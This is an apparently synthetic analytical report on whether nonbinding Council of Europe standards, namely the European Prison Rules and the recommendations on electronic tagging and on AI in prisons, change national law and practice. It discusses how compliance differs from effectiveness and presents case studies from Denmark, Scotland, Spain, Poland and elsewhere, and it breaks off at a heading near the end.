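# Does Nonbinding International Soft Law Change State Practice on Emerging Technology? The Council of Europe's Penal Record and AI Frameworks

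## Soft law, and how to tell whether it changed anything

Soft law usually means international standards that states adopt or endorse without taking on a legal duty to obey them. Examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Basel accord on how much capital banks should hold. Governments negotiate these texts, sometimes for years, and cite them against one another, but ignoring one does not by itself break the law.

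Whether these standards change what states do is an old question in international law. It has become more pressing because much of what governments have agreed about artificial intelligence (AI) is nonbinding. The AI texts are recent and have left little record, but the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, has a much longer record on prisons. It has issued nonbinding standards on them since 1973, has added others on probation and electronic tagging, and in 2024 adopted one on the use of AI by prison and probation services.

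The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. Ten western European governments founded it by treaty, the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), and gave it a seat in Strasbourg. The EU can pass legislation that binds its members. The Council's governing body, the Committee of Ministers, on which each state's foreign minister or a deputy has one vote, cannot. Under the Statute it takes binding decisions only about the organisation's own internal affairs. If it wants its members to act differently it can conclude a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, or it can address a recommendation to governments, which binds nobody. (The European Court of Human Rights, also in Strasbourg, does give judgments that bind the states they go against, but under a separate treaty.)

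Monitoring bodies also make recommendations. The anti-torture committee, for example, sends them to a state after visiting its places of detention. Like Committee of Ministers recommendations, these are nonbinding, but a Committee of Ministers recommendation sets a general standard for all members, while a monitoring body's recommendation concerns what its visitors found in one country.

### How a penal recommendation comes about

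The Council for Penological Co-operation, a committee of prison and probation officials, is responsible for drafting. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Council for Penological Co-operation (PC-CP)* (2025), each government sends one representative of the highest possible rank in its prison, probation or juvenile justice service. The full committee meets once a year for three days. A working group of nine members, who sit in a personal capacity, meets three times a year to do the detailed work, and outside experts write the drafts. The operation is small, with two secretariat posts and a meetings budget of about €97,000 for 2026.

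The European Committee on Crime Problems sits above it and has steered the Council's criminal law work since 1958, overseeing more than 40 conventions. The committee decides by two-thirds of the votes cast, and the drafts it approves go to the ministers. The Council of Europe's *About the European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC)* describes recommendations as the instrument for areas where a binding text was not possible or not necessary. A recommendation can therefore mean either that states refused a binding duty or that they saw no need for one.

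The text on AI in prisons shows the sequence. The penological council's secretary, Ilina Taneva, told Justice Trends in *Guidelines for the safe and ethical implementation of AI in prisons* that the crime problems committee had decided AI belonged on the council's agenda. It had been there since 2019. The experts in that interview were the head of IT at the Swedish prison and probation service, the manager of a "smart prison" project in Finland and a Spanish professor of criminal law. In October 2023 national delegates met in Paris, proposed amendments and argued about timing. The Council of Europe's *Summary Meeting Report* (2023) records that the leadership of the crime problems committee wanted to hold the text back until the Council of Europe had finished its binding convention on AI. Most delegations objected because they had already waited once, their mandate ran out that December,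 and prison services urgently needed guidance. They partly succeeded. The crime problems committee approved the draft in November 2023, but the ministers did not adopt it until 9 October 2024, after the convention was complete.

The ministers acted under Article 15.b of the Statute, which allows the Committee of Ministers to make recommendations to governments and to request that they report what action they have taken. Formally, adoption requires a unanimous vote, but in 1994 the ministers made a gentleman's agreement that no delegation would insist on unanimity once a recommendation had the support of two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members. With 46 members, 24 votes can therefore be enough, provided that no more than 12 states vote against. A recommendation may thus be addressed to a state that never supported it, and "the member states endorsed it" may not mean that all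 of them did. Before 1979 the Committee called its recommendations resolutions, which is why the European Prison Rules, its main standards on running prisons, were first issued as a resolution.

The only follow-up that the Statute attaches to a recommendation is that the ministers may ask governments what they have done. In the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024), the AI text, the ministers call on governments to be guided by its principles in legislation, policy and practice, and to translate and circulate it, but they do not ask anyone to report back. The penological council, which drafts the texts, is not always required to check their effect either. In its terms of reference for 2018–2019, the Council of Europe told it to assess how the prison rules and other recommendations were working. Its deliverables for 2024–2027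 are new and revised texts, annual penal statistics and a yearly conference of directors, and do not include such an assessment.

### Why states choose texts that do not bind them

States routinely negotiate an agreement line by line and then declare it unenforceable, which large private firms rarely do with a final contract. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) starts from this puzzle and offers four explanations.

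Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations for why states use soft law. The first is coordination: when every state is content to follow a common rule once there is one, any agreed text will do, and a nonbinding text may be easier to produce. The second is "loss avoidance". A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, and its partners gain nothing equivalent, so when breaches are likely the parties may all be better off with a weaker commitment. The third, "delegation", applies where states doubt that today's rule will suit future conditions. Soft law lets a state or group of states depart from the rule with milder consequences, and so press the others towards a better one without a formal renegotiation. The fourth is "international common law", their term for the nonbinding interpretations that courts and international organisations place on binding rules. Through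 these, states that want closer cooperation can raise expectations even of states that would never have consented to a stricter treaty.

Coordination explains little about prisons, since a cell in Norway does not have to match a cell in Italy. International common law fits better, because the Council's penal standards can be read as an interpretation of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member but contains no detail on how to run a prison. Delegation obviously applies to technology, and the AI recommendation provides for regular review and revision.

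If Guzman and Meyer's loss-avoidance theory is right, hard law influences conduct more than soft law does, and states choose soft law partly where they expect some of them to fall short. A comparison between treaties and recommendations would then mix the effect of the legal form with the reasons for choosing it. A poor record for recommendations might mean that soft law is weak, or that states keep it for the problems on which they expect to fail.

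Scholars do not agree on where soft law begins and ends. Some, such as the French jurist Prosper Weil, have held that nonbinding commitments are not law. Negotiators hardly ever use the label, which comes from analysts, as Raustiala (2005) notes in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*. Guzman and Meyer instead describe a spectrum from treaties to purely political positions. One of their hard cases is SALT II, the arms treaty that the United States signed in 1979 and never ratified. The Reagan administration disclaimed any legal obligation but undertook to keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides did so for several years. Their definition also covers the rulings of international courts, insofar as they influence states that were not parties to the case. The narrower definition given at the outset excludes court rulings, which makes it possible to ask separately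 what a court adds to a recommendation.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is a match between a state's conduct and a standard, whatever the reason for the match. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the standard caused. Researchers can establish compliance by comparing what the standard requires with what the state does now, but to establish effectiveness they also need to estimate what the state would have done without the standard.

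Compliance with a standard can be high even when the standard has changed little. Suppose that ten states endorse a standard under which every prisoner should spend at least eight hours a day outside the cell. Five years later an evaluator finds that eight of the ten comply, a rate of 80 per cent. Seven of those eight already gave their prisoners eight hours before the standard existed. Only one state moved, from six hours to eight, so the standard changed the conduct of one state in ten.

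Even that figure rests on assumptions about what states would have done without the standard, which the compliance rate doesn't show. The one state that moved may have had a new government that was going to extend the hours anyway, in which case the standard changed nothing. Or one of the seven might have cut its hours in a budget crisis without the standard to cite, in which case the standard did more than the count shows.

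Low compliance can also hide real influence. If a ninth state in the example, which used to let prisoners out for one hour a day, raised this to five because of the standard, it would still fail the test, and the compliance rate would stay at 80 per cent. Yet its prisoners would gain four hours a day, twice the gain in the state that moved from six to eight and counts as a success. The more demanding the standard, the more of its influence will take this form, and an evaluator who records only "complies" or "does not comply" will miss all of it. Delegation is another reason for caution, because a state that openly departs from a soft rule may be trying to get the others to improve it.

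Conversely, compliance can be high even when an agreement has no influence. Raustiala observes that some international agreements require deep policy changes, while others require little or merely ratify what states already do. Compliance with the second kind will be nearly perfect from the start. A body can therefore raise its compliance rate by requiring less of states, so the rate means little unless we know how much the standard differed from existing practice when states endorsed it.

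Much of the older research on soft law measured compliance. In the late 1990s the lawyer Dinah Shelton directed a three-year study for the American Society of International Law that compared cases from human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. De Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999) reported her preliminary findings in *Commitment and Compliance*. States complied better when obligations were specific, when somebody monitored them, and when the soft text was linked to binding law, as most in the study were. They also complied better with rules to abstain from something than with rules to act, and intrusive rules about domestic affairs appeared harder to comply with than rules about common areas. Compliance tended to be better with regional arrangements than with global ones.

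Prison standards have some of the features on that list that favor compliance and lack others. They are regional and backed by a binding human rights treaty, but they reach deep into domestic administration, and most require a state to do something and pay for it. The findings help predict where compliance will be high. They are weaker evidence of influence, since a specific rule against doing something may be one that many states already followed.

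### Four levels at which to look for change

"State practice" covers what a state's legislature, agencies and staff do, as distinct from what the state endorses in Strasbourg. A standard can reach some of these people without reaching others, so it helps to look separately at officials' awareness, written law, daily practice, and outcomes for the people affected.

For example, software can score a prisoner's risk of reoffending or violence. Under the AI recommendation, decisions that follow from such an assessment should remain with designated professionals and should not be automated.

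Awareness means that the officials who could act on the rule, such as the director of the service, the people who buy the software and the lawyers who draft the regulations, know it exists. The usual evidence is translations, training materials and staff surveys. Attendance at drafting meetings is partial evidence. The participant list for the Paris meeting includes national delegates from 30 of the 46 member states, several of whom attended online.

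Law on paper means that a statute, regulation or internal instruction reserves the decision to a professional. This is the easiest level to check, because the texts are usually public and a researcher can compare their wording with the recommendation's. It also reveals the least about what happens in a prison. An officer with a heavy caseload may accept every score the software produces, which makes the professional's decision a formality even though the regulation follows the recommendation.

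Daily practice is what the officer does with the score. Observing it takes inspections, samples of case files, or interviews with staff and prisoners who have no reason to flatter the service. Outcomes are a further step away, and assessing them would mean checking whether fewer people stay in a high-security wing because of a mistaken score, and whether those who do can get the decision corrected.

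Soft law is effective when it changes conduct, which can be seen in law and in daily practice. Awareness of the standard comes before that change, and outcomes are the reason for wanting it. These levels do not always follow one another in order. A prison governor who has read the standard can alter the routine of one prison without any change in the law, and a ministry can copy a paragraph into a regulation that no governor ever opens. Evidence from one level is therefore poor evidence about the next, so when a study reports that a recommendation "had an impact", readers need to check which level it examined.

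### Obstacles to proving cause

The drafting procedure makes it hard to separate a standard's effect from prior agreement. The officials who shape a penal recommendation run, or work for, the services to which it applies, and they have little reason to propose what their own ministries would refuse. The standard may therefore only record what the better-run services already do. Finding out what each state did beforehand would help, but it is hard to decide when "beforehand" ended. The AI text was on the agenda for about five years, during which officials read drafts and could take ideas home. A researcher who counts only changes made after adoption will treat any change from those years as prior agreement, though the drafts may have caused some of it.

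Other pressures usually act on states at the same time as a recommendation. According to its crime problems committee, the Council updates its penal standards in the light of the Strasbourg court's judgments and the anti-torture committee's work, so the same demand can reach a prison ministry as a recommendation, a judgment and a visit report. The preamble to the AI recommendation also cites EU data protection law, the Council's new AI convention and an AI recommendation from the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, and the recommendation's definition of AI follows the convention's. A state that tightened its rules on prison software in 2025 could have been responding to any of these, and timing would not show which. Better evidence would be an official document that gives the recommendation as the reason, or national rules that use wording found only in the recommendation. A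 comparison with states that faced the other pressures but had not taken part in the recommendation would also help, but such states are scarce within the Council of Europe, where every member receives every recommendation.

When the Committee of Ministers uses its Article 15.b power, it receives each government's description of itself. For example, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024), the plan for following up a 2024 recommendation on hate crime was to send national representatives a survey with two or three open questions and turn the answers into a compilation of promising practices. This is a sensible way to spread ideas but a flawed measurement, because it gathers successes, leaves each state to choose what to mention, and allows a state that has done nothing to stay silent. Self-reports also tend to be more accurate about legislation than about practice,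 since an official can describe the law from a desk in the ministry but may not know what officers do on a night shift.

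## How the European Prison Rules enter national law

The European Prison Rules cover details of daily prison life, such as the size of cell windows and the number of meals a day, so a national law could copy or ignore many provisions.

### Four versions and their UN model

Prison reformers and officials wanted common standards long before any organisation could issue them. The penal lawyer Dirk van Zyl Smit, in *International Prison Standards and Transnational Criminal Justice*, traces the idea to a series of international congresses that began in Frankfurt in 1846. A successor body began drafting minimum rules in 1926, the League of Nations endorsed its draft in 1934, and a UN congress in Geneva agreed on the Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners in 1955. The drafters wrote that they sought only to set out what was generally accepted as good practice, on the basis of "the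 general consensus of contemporary thought", and not to describe a model system.

Over the next sixty years the UN made one minor amendment to this text. According to van Zyl Smit, many resisted an update because they feared it would give the rules more weight. In 2015 the General Assembly adopted a revision, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, which among other things prohibits solitary confinement for more than 15 days.

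According to the Council of Europe's *European Prison Rules Commentary* (2020), the European rules began in 1973 as an adaptation of the UN's 1955 rules to European conditions. The 1987 version, the first to be called the European Prison Rules, was thoroughly rewritten to bring the needs of administrators, staff and prisoners into one approach. By 2003 the European Court of Human Rights had issued many judgments on prisoners and the anti-torture committee had developed its own standards, and the Council wanted to update the Rules to reflect both.

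The resulting 2006 version opens with nine basic principles, one of which is that a lack of resources does not justify conditions that infringe prisoners' human rights. Earlier versions had put more faith in rehabilitation. Skrobotowicz (2025) explains in *Execution of Custodial Sentence in the Light of International Law Standards* that the 2006 drafters considered imprisonment harmful in itself and asked prisons to limit the harm by keeping life inside as close as possible to life outside.

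The 2020 revision was narrower. The Council of Europe at first planned to update only the official commentary, but its advisers concluded that this could not account for all the developments since 2006, including the Nelson Mandela Rules. After some debate, the European Committee on Crime Problems let the drafters revise the rules themselves in eight areas, among them women prisoners, foreign prisoners, restraints, complaints, staffing, inspection and solitary confinement.

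### Drafting and the right to opt out

The advisers were van Zyl Smit and Harvey Slade, so van Zyl Smit's account of the Rules' influence is partly about his own work. An official from the anti-torture committee and another from the Strasbourg court supported them. Two non-governmental organisations, Penal Reform International and the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), sent line-by-line amendments in 2018. Their submission, which the Council of Europe published, asked that the limits on separating a prisoner from others apply whatever a prison calls the practice, and the new rule on separation works that way. But the text still had to go through the usual committees of national officials.

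Under the ministers' rules of procedure, a government that dislikes one provision can let the whole recommendation pass and reserve the right to comply or not with that provision. Denmark did this in 2006 with the Rule that requires medical staff to visit prisoners in solitary confinement every day. The Danish representative objected that this raised serious ethical concerns, because the staff might in effect be pronouncing prisoners fit for more solitary confinement.

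In 2020 Denmark renewed that reservation and added others, which appear in a footnote to the Council of Europe's *European Prison Rules* (2020). The revised rules give prisoners separated from others for security or safety at least two hours of meaningful human contact a day. Denmark objected that effective compliance raised concerns about staff security and welfare and would require more staff than its prison service had. It also reserved its position on three rules about solitary confinement as a punishment, because Danish law did not include their requirements.

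Although the Rules are not binding, a state has reason to reserve the right not to follow them if its officials expect courts, inspectors or campaigners to treat them as something the government has agreed to. Reservations also help in measuring the Rules' influence, because they record how a state's law differed from the standard on the day of adoption. A state that makes no reservation may already comply, may intend to, or may not care.

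### What governments reported in 2011

The ministers ask governments to translate the Rules and distribute them to judges, prison staff and prisoners. By 2011 the Council of Europe's website had versions in 27 languages. Denmark had sent its translation to every workplace in the prison and probation service, and Estonia had put a book on the Rules in prison libraries.

That year the penological council also asked governments what they had done with the 2006 version. Van Zyl Smit reports that 34 states replied and that only the United Kingdom said the Rules had not affected its legislation or practices. The Council of Europe's *Summary of the Replies Given to the Questionnaire* (2011) gives a more mixed picture. In it, 24 states said they had reviewed their legislation, standards and practices to bring them into line with the Rules, and two had a review scheduled. Eight said they had not: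 Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Iceland, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, which replied for England and Wales.

Neither count is strong evidence, because the question covered reviews made "if needed" and reviews still to come. A state could answer yes without having changed anything, or no because it thought its law was good enough. States also interpreted the question differently. The Czech Republic answered no but explained that its prison service's internal rules corresponded with the European ones. Austria answered yes, and the only measure it cited was the introduction of electronic monitoring, which the Rules do not call for. Poland cited the same measure but answered no. Italy had translated the Rules and distributed them through its regional prison directorates in 2007, so officials there could know the text well without any review of the law.

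Some replies are more informative. Denmark sent out a note with its translation, describing the main changes in the Rules and the changes they had caused in Danish regulations. Evidence of causation is rarely stronger than this. Denmark had also made a reservation, which suggests that its officials went through the text rule by rule and acted on much of what they did not reject. France wrote a manual of professional practice based on the Rules and had an outside body certify prisons' practices against it. Serbia listed new regulations on discipline, the use of force and the classification of prisoners. The entry for England and Wales is "No", with no measures listed.

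### Scotland, Spain and Poland

In Scotland, which runs its own prisons, the Rules came in through a court. Some prisoners had no toilet in their cells and used a bucket at night, which they emptied in the morning, a practice known as "slopping out". A prisoner with severe eczema sued, and in 2004 the court found that his conditions, including slopping out, were inhuman or degrading. It cited the European Prison Rules, then in their 1987 version, and Strasbourg judgments, and gave considerable weight to the anti-torture committee's reports. The authorities then built enough facilities to end slopping out throughout the system.

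Van Zyl Smit offers the case as a good example of European standards combining to practical effect, and it is, but it is hard to say what the Rules contributed. The claim rested on the prisoner's human rights, and the Rules helped the court decide what those rights meant in a cell. The Scottish executive already accepted that slopping out was wrong and had promised to deal with it, but had failed to do so. It lacked a sufficient reason to spend the money until the judgment supplied one.

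A longer study of Spain appears in *Europe in Prisons* (2017), a collection edited by the criminologists Tom Daems and Luc Robert on what effect, if any, European institutions have had on national prison policy. The chapter, *European Prison Policy and Spanish Prison Practices*, describes how Spain transformed its prison law after Franco's death in 1975. Parliament passed a new prison act in 1979, and Spain came to offer prisoners a high standard of rights, chances of rehabilitation and, later, alternatives to imprisonment.

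In other respects Spain moved away from what the Council of Europe recommends. The Criminal Code of 1995 abolished the credits that prisoners had used to shorten their sentences and raised the penalties for some offences. Spain also has no universal system of early release. According to the chapter, the longer sentences and the lack of universal early release are contrary to the Council's recommendations, mainly its texts on sentencing, overcrowding and parole rather than the Rules.

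The dates do not show what caused the improvements. The 1979 act came six years after the first European version of the rules, but also one year after a democratic constitution, and a country leaving a dictatorship had its own reasons to treat prisoners better. Spanish professors of criminal law also played a part, arguing in print for alternatives to prison and then sitting on the commissions that drafted the new code. The pattern may be partly due to who makes the decisions. A prison service can improve its regime largely by itself, but parliament decides the length of sentences, and voters notice it.

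The collection is limited for this report because it concentrates on the Strasbourg court and the anti-torture committee. Anagnostou and Skleparis's chapter, *Human Rights in European Prisons*, starts from 165 judgments and follows the reforms that came after them. The Spanish chapter deliberately treats binding and nonbinding European sources together because they interact, which is reasonable but means the chapter cannot isolate the effect of the Rules.

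Skrobotowicz, a penal lawyer at the Catholic University of Lublin, concludes that Polish law meets most of the standards in the 2006 Rules, but that there is a significant gap between the law and what happens in prisons. About 61,200 people were serving sentences in Poland in late 2024, and roughly 8,000 more were awaiting trial. Overcrowding and a shortage of money make it hard to find prisoners work, teach them or treat them individually. In 2008 the Constitutional Tribunal condemned a provision that let prison directors temporarily hold people in cells with less than three square metres per person, and the provision was repealed. Ordinary courts still dismiss most prisoners' claims for compensation over crowded cells, some on the ground that the plaintiff had not been singled out and other inmates lived in the same conditions.

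Skrobotowicz also finds several provisions in the Penal Enforcement Code that match the 2006 Rules, such as extra help for prisoners in the last stage of a sentence. But the Code dates from 1997, and the case for better preparation for release already appeared in the explanation published with its draft in 1994. Unless later amendments added these provisions, the 2006 Rules cannot have caused them. The 1987 version may have, or Polish and European drafters may have drawn on the same ideas. The existing match could also be an innocent explanation for Poland's "no" in 2011, since a state whose code already fits the Rules has little to review.

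### A transnational legal order?

Van Zyl Smit thinks these national cases are part of a "transnational legal order", an idea he borrows from the scholars Terence Halliday and Gregory Shaffer. He sets three requirements for such an order. Prison conditions must be subject to law, some process must push that law in a particular direction, and the process must work across borders. The first is easy to meet, because every modern state regulates its prisons by law. For the other two, he points to the number of bodies that apply the same texts: international courts, inspectors, professional associations of prison managers, campaigners and national authorities, whose role he considers decisive.

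His most striking evidence comes from the transfer of prisoners between states. Under EU law, a court that has evidence of a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment in another member state's prisons must assess that risk before it hands a suspect over, and it may rely on Council of Europe documents to do so. In 2018 Britain, which wanted to return Nigerian prisoners without their consent, agreed to pay almost £700,000 for a 112-bed wing in a Lagos prison, which it described as "UN compliant". Neither government would probably have used such a phrase if prison standards were only a matter of national preference.

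An obvious objection is that states adopt rules they already accept, and the history of the Rules partly supports this. The UN drafters said in 1955 that they were recording a consensus. European prison systems had become remarkably similar in the nineteenth century, before any international organisation issued standards, because officials visited one another's prisons and shared ideas. Van Zyl Smit concedes that common standards could in principle emerge in each country independently. Prison managers also like much of the Rules. In an anonymous poll of 29 officials at a 2011 conference of prison and probation directors, reported in the Council of Europe's *Analysis of the Questionnaire* (2011), 28 supported the rule on consulting prisoners about daily life in prison. In the same poll, 11 favoured a binding European instrument and 15 opposed one.

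The objection explains why governments sign better than it explains what happens afterwards. The person who accepts a rule in Strasbourg on a state's behalf is usually a prison official, and those who must carry it out or pay for it may not have accepted it. In Scotland, the executive accepted that slopping out should end but had not ended it. A prisoner's lawyer, an inspector or a prison manager can cite a published standard against the rest of the government. Denmark's reservations also show that the texts sometimes contain provisions a state has not accepted.

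Van Zyl Smit concludes that the standards have at least some impact on national law and practice some of the time, so the claim that they have none is easy to dismiss. That seems right, but it is a much smaller claim than "order" suggests. There is plenty of evidence that courts, inspectors and governments use the Rules, but the evidence that national law would have turned out differently without them is limited to a few cases, such as the Danish regulations. He also takes seriously the argument that better standards can enlarge prison systems. On one account, the campaign against slopping out brought Scotland money to expand its whole prison system.

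### Solitary confinement and the missing number

States would not need to bargain over the wording of the European Prison Rules if they only endorsed what they already did. In the 2020 revision they bargained hardest over solitary confinement, which the 2006 Rules covered briefly as a punishment and hardly at all as a security measure. By 2017 the drafters had before them the 14-day limit on solitary confinement as a punishment that the anti-torture committee had recommended since 2011, and the 15-day limit in the Nelson Mandela Rules.

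The revised Rules do not specify a maximum length for solitary confinement. The European NPM Forum's *Updating the European Prison Rules* (2020), a newsletter article for national bodies that inspect places of detention, reports that several member states opposed a time limit. It does not name them, but it includes a contribution from Hugh Chetwynd, the anti-torture committee official who followed the negotiations. As a compromise, each state must set the maximum in its own national law. A participant in the revision told the website Prison Insider that states were not yet ready to outlaw solitary confinement and that the important thing had been to get them to agree to limit it.

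Leaving details to national law was not new. The rule on accommodation covers floor space, light and ventilation but leaves the specific minimums to national law, and the rule on food does the same for energy and protein. "National law" here includes regulations, orders and court decisions as well as acts of parliament.

A state that caps solitary confinement at three days and one that caps it at ninety would both comply with this rule, and an evaluator who counts compliance would score them equally. The second state would violate the Nelson Mandela Rules, which set a limit of 15 days. Judges can also apply a specific limit, as a court in British Columbia did in 2018 when it relied heavily on the UN rules to prohibit continuous segregation beyond 15 days. It could not have taken that limit from the European Rules, which don't specify one.

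Even this vaguely worded rule called for a change in Danish law, because Denmark had no statutory maximum. Denmark reserved the right not to make the change, but added that it was considering amendments to its disciplinary rules. APT's *Revised European Prison Rules provide greater human rights protection* lists the duty to set a maximum among the revision's important limits. The text is more precise where the drafters could get agreement. It prohibits solitary confinement for children, pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and parents with infants in prison. It also entitles prisoners separated on security or safety grounds, including those isolated because of COVID-19, to two hours of contact a day, which an inspector can check.

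The commentary mentions both limits missing from the Rules, 14 days and 15 days. Van Zyl Smit and Slade (2020), in *What's new in the 2020 European Prison Rules*, expect that a state which sets a longer maximum will be challenged in the Strasbourg court and may well lose. But the commentary has a lower standing than the Rules. A May 2018 draft, the Council of Europe's *Revised Commentary to Recommendation CM/Rec(2006)2* (2018), recommended that governments be guided by the Rules "and the commentary thereto". The text ministers adopted two years later asks governments to be guided by the Rules, but only to translate and distribute the commentary.

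Van Zyl Smit and Slade suggest that European states refused a limit on solitary confinement that the UN General Assembly had adopted five years earlier partly because the Strasbourg court had come to cite the Rules so often. Governments now examined each amendment as something that might bind their prison services, if only indirectly. Guzman and Meyer's loss-avoidance theory predicts much the same, since states will want a weaker commitment where they would lose more from a breach. The UN was long reluctant to change its 1955 rules for a similar reason. Ireland, meanwhile, had amended its legislation in 2017 to abolish solitary confinement, three years before the European text called on states to set a limit.

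## Recommendations on electronic monitoring and AI in prisons

The European Prison Rules cover prison life as a whole, and the Council of Europe has also issued recommendations on two technologies that prison and probation services buy. CM/Rec(2014)4 covers electronic monitoring, usually by an ankle tag that shows whether a suspect or offender is at home or where they have been, and CM/Rec(2024)5 covers artificial intelligence. The penological council drafted both, and services that add AI to a tag are also supposed to respect the guarantees in CM/Rec(2014)4.

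Researchers have had time to study what states did after the electronic monitoring recommendation, and one team did so in unusual detail. The AI recommendation dates from October 2024, and the evidence on it consists mostly of translations, meetings and a few AI systems that prison or probation services run.

### Tagging before 2014

Most European tags use radio frequency. A unit in the wearer's home picks up the tag's signal and alerts a monitoring centre if the wearer is out during curfew hours. GPS tags record movements, live or for later inspection, so the authorities can also use them to keep someone away from a particular place, such as a victim's street. The wearer can remove either kind, so neither prevents anyone from fleeing or offending, but the authorities get an early warning and evidence of the breach. Britain was the first country in Europe to use tags, in the late 1980s, and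 they have since spread to every stage of the criminal process: before trial, as a sentence, as a condition of early release and after a prison term has ended.

According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Commentary to Recommendation on Electronic Monitoring* (2013), a conference of prison directors asked for detailed standards in 2011, and many probation services wanted to make clear that an electronic tag should never replace the working relationship between an officer and an offender. But the European Committee on Crime Problems instructed the drafters not to prescribe what national legislation should contain, so they wrote general principles. Each state could choose whether a judge, a prosecutor, or a prison or probation agency orders a tag, as long as the person could seek judicial review of an administrative decision. The drafters did not settle whether a short period of total confinement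 is more or less proportionate than a longer period of evening curfew, but they advised against confining people at home for 24 hours a day because families carry much of the burden.

The nearest thing to a record of what states did beforehand is Mike Nellis's *Survey of Electronic Monitoring (EM) in Europe* (2013), an analysis of a questionnaire that the penological council had sent to the officials responsible for tagging in every member state. Twenty-three countries replied, some only to say that they did not use tagging. No country had rejected it in principle. Spain reported 1,746 people on tags at the end of 2012, while the German federal GPS scheme, for serious sexual and violent offenders who had left prison, had 28. In most countries, people had to consent to being tagged. Most had set minimum and maximum periods, and 24-hour confinement was not uncommon.

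Nellis warned that the answers did not allow exact comparisons. Reported costs ran from €3.50 a day per person in Sweden to €180 in Finland, partly because countries had counted different things. His table of caseloads has no entry for France or for England and Wales, both heavy users. Even so, the survey recorded some facts before the ministers adopted the recommendation, and most penal standards lack even that much evidence. It shows, for example, that state agencies already ran tagging in most countries and that few countries, Scotland among them, left the whole service to a private company.

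### A year later in five jurisdictions

Between autumn 2014 and early 2016, Hucklesby, Beyens and colleagues compared how electronic tags were used in Belgium, England and Wales, Germany, the Netherlands and Scotland, which differ enormously in scale. For *Creativity and Effectiveness in the use of electronic monitoring* (2016), they read the laws and policies, then spent 75 days watching staff fit and remove tags, run monitoring centres and deal with breaches. They also held 191 interviews with ministers, judges, probation officers, contractors' staff and others.

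| Jurisdiction | Days of observation | Interviews | People tagged on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 19 | 29 | 1,967 (May 2014) |
| England and Wales | 18 | 68 | 11,742 (November 2015) |
| Germany | 11 | 30 | 113 (August 2015) |
| Netherlands | 18 | 34 | 367 (March 2014) |
| Scotland | 9 | 30 | 808 (2014) |

The team measured adherence to the recommendation in two ways. They asked most interviewees whether they knew of it and whether it had influenced policy or practice, and they assessed compliance themselves from what they had read and seen. Separating the two measures was a good decision because the results differ sharply.

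Few interviewees in any of the five jurisdictions had heard of the recommendation. Most of those who had were in senior posts, and some had helped to draft it. All five jurisdictions nevertheless broadly adhered to its 40 rules, which Hucklesby and colleagues attributed to the rules' rather vague wording. On closer inspection, they judged that compliance was sometimes "more technical than real". The crime problems committee's instruction to the drafters partly explains this, because very different laws can easily satisfy principles that do not prescribe legislation.

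Under Rule 1, law should regulate the use of tagging, including its types and duration. Scotland came closest, with legislation on each use, its length, the exclusions and the type of technology. Belgium relied partly on statute and partly on ministerial circulars. In England and Wales, legislation covered tagging as part of a sentence and for early release, but pre-trial tagging rested on general bail law, and police forces ran "voluntary" schemes with no legal framework. Courts in the German state of Hesse accepted tagging in probation orders although no law regulated it, and the Dutch relied mostly on instructions to prosecutors. These arrangements differ widely, but under the 2013 draft commentary, as under the European Prison Rules, "law" has a broad meaning, so a circular would satisfy Rule 1.

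In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, the Dutch state secretary for justice reported that explicit legal bases for every use of tagging, which rule 1 recommends, were still in preparation. The state secretary presented this as an answer to the national justice inspectorate, which had asked for better legislation. The letter does not mention rule 1, but it does cite the European Convention on Human Rights. The inspectorate had also suggested a power to detain tagged people during a long technical failure. The state secretary did not take this up directly, because the Convention lists the grounds on which a state may detain someone and a technical fault is not explicitly among them.

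Under Rule 9, when private companies take part in tagging, public authorities should remain responsible for the treatment of the people concerned. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands complied, because companies there mainly supplied equipment and technical support. England and Wales and Scotland may have complied technically, but in practice tagged people dealt mostly with the contractor's staff. Nellis had recorded much the same difference a few years earlier, when the Belgian prison service and the Dutch probation agencies were buying in equipment and Scotland had contracted the work out to the security company G4S. The three complying states had therefore organised their services this way before the rule existed. Of the five jurisdictions, the Netherlands had increased the state's role, for a mixture of ideological and pragmatic reasons according to Hucklesby and colleagues. Policy-makers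 in England and Wales did not want change.

Under Rule 17, which is more specific, national law should regulate how time on a tag before trial is deducted from a later sentence. Belgium and England and Wales deducted this time from prison terms but not from other penalties. Someone who spent four months on a tag awaiting trial and was then sentenced to more tagging would get no credit for those months. In the Netherlands, the judge decided. The researchers included the point in their own recommendations.

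Rules 29 to 32, on data, provide the study's best evidence on whether the recommendation caused changes in practice. All five jurisdictions complied to varying degrees. Germany was the strictest, destroying location data after two months unless a criminal case needed them as evidence, but interviewees there said this came from domestic legislation, not the recommendation. England and Wales kept their data indefinitely, as did Scotland. The researchers still credited them with strict protection because the government enforced rules on handling through its contracts, which suggests that a finding of broad adherence can be generous. Dutch interviewees worried about the lack of rules on storing and sharing data. The use of location data from the English police schemes was completely unregulated, and at least one force was reportedly sending crime data to a tagging company so that the company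 could compare them with the tracks of the people it monitored.

Under Rule 40, the last rule, states should arrange independent research and evaluation so that authorities can make informed decisions. All five jurisdictions did poorly on this. Little research existed, and none routinely published even basic statistics. In England and Wales, the researchers were delayed because they needed the cooperation of past and present contractors to obtain data. Limited data also kept them from drawing any statistical conclusions about whether tagging works.

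Hucklesby and colleagues note that they did their interviews in 2015, about a year after the ministers adopted the recommendation in 2014. Contracts and legislation take longer than a year to change, and low awareness after a year does not show that a text will never have influence. But the short interval makes it even less likely that the recommendation caused the compliance the researchers saw. If five jurisdictions already matched most of the rules within a year, and hardly anyone working in them knew the rules existed, most of the match must be older than the text. The few who did know were senior enough to write policy, so the recommendation could still have had some influence through them.

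### Ten years later

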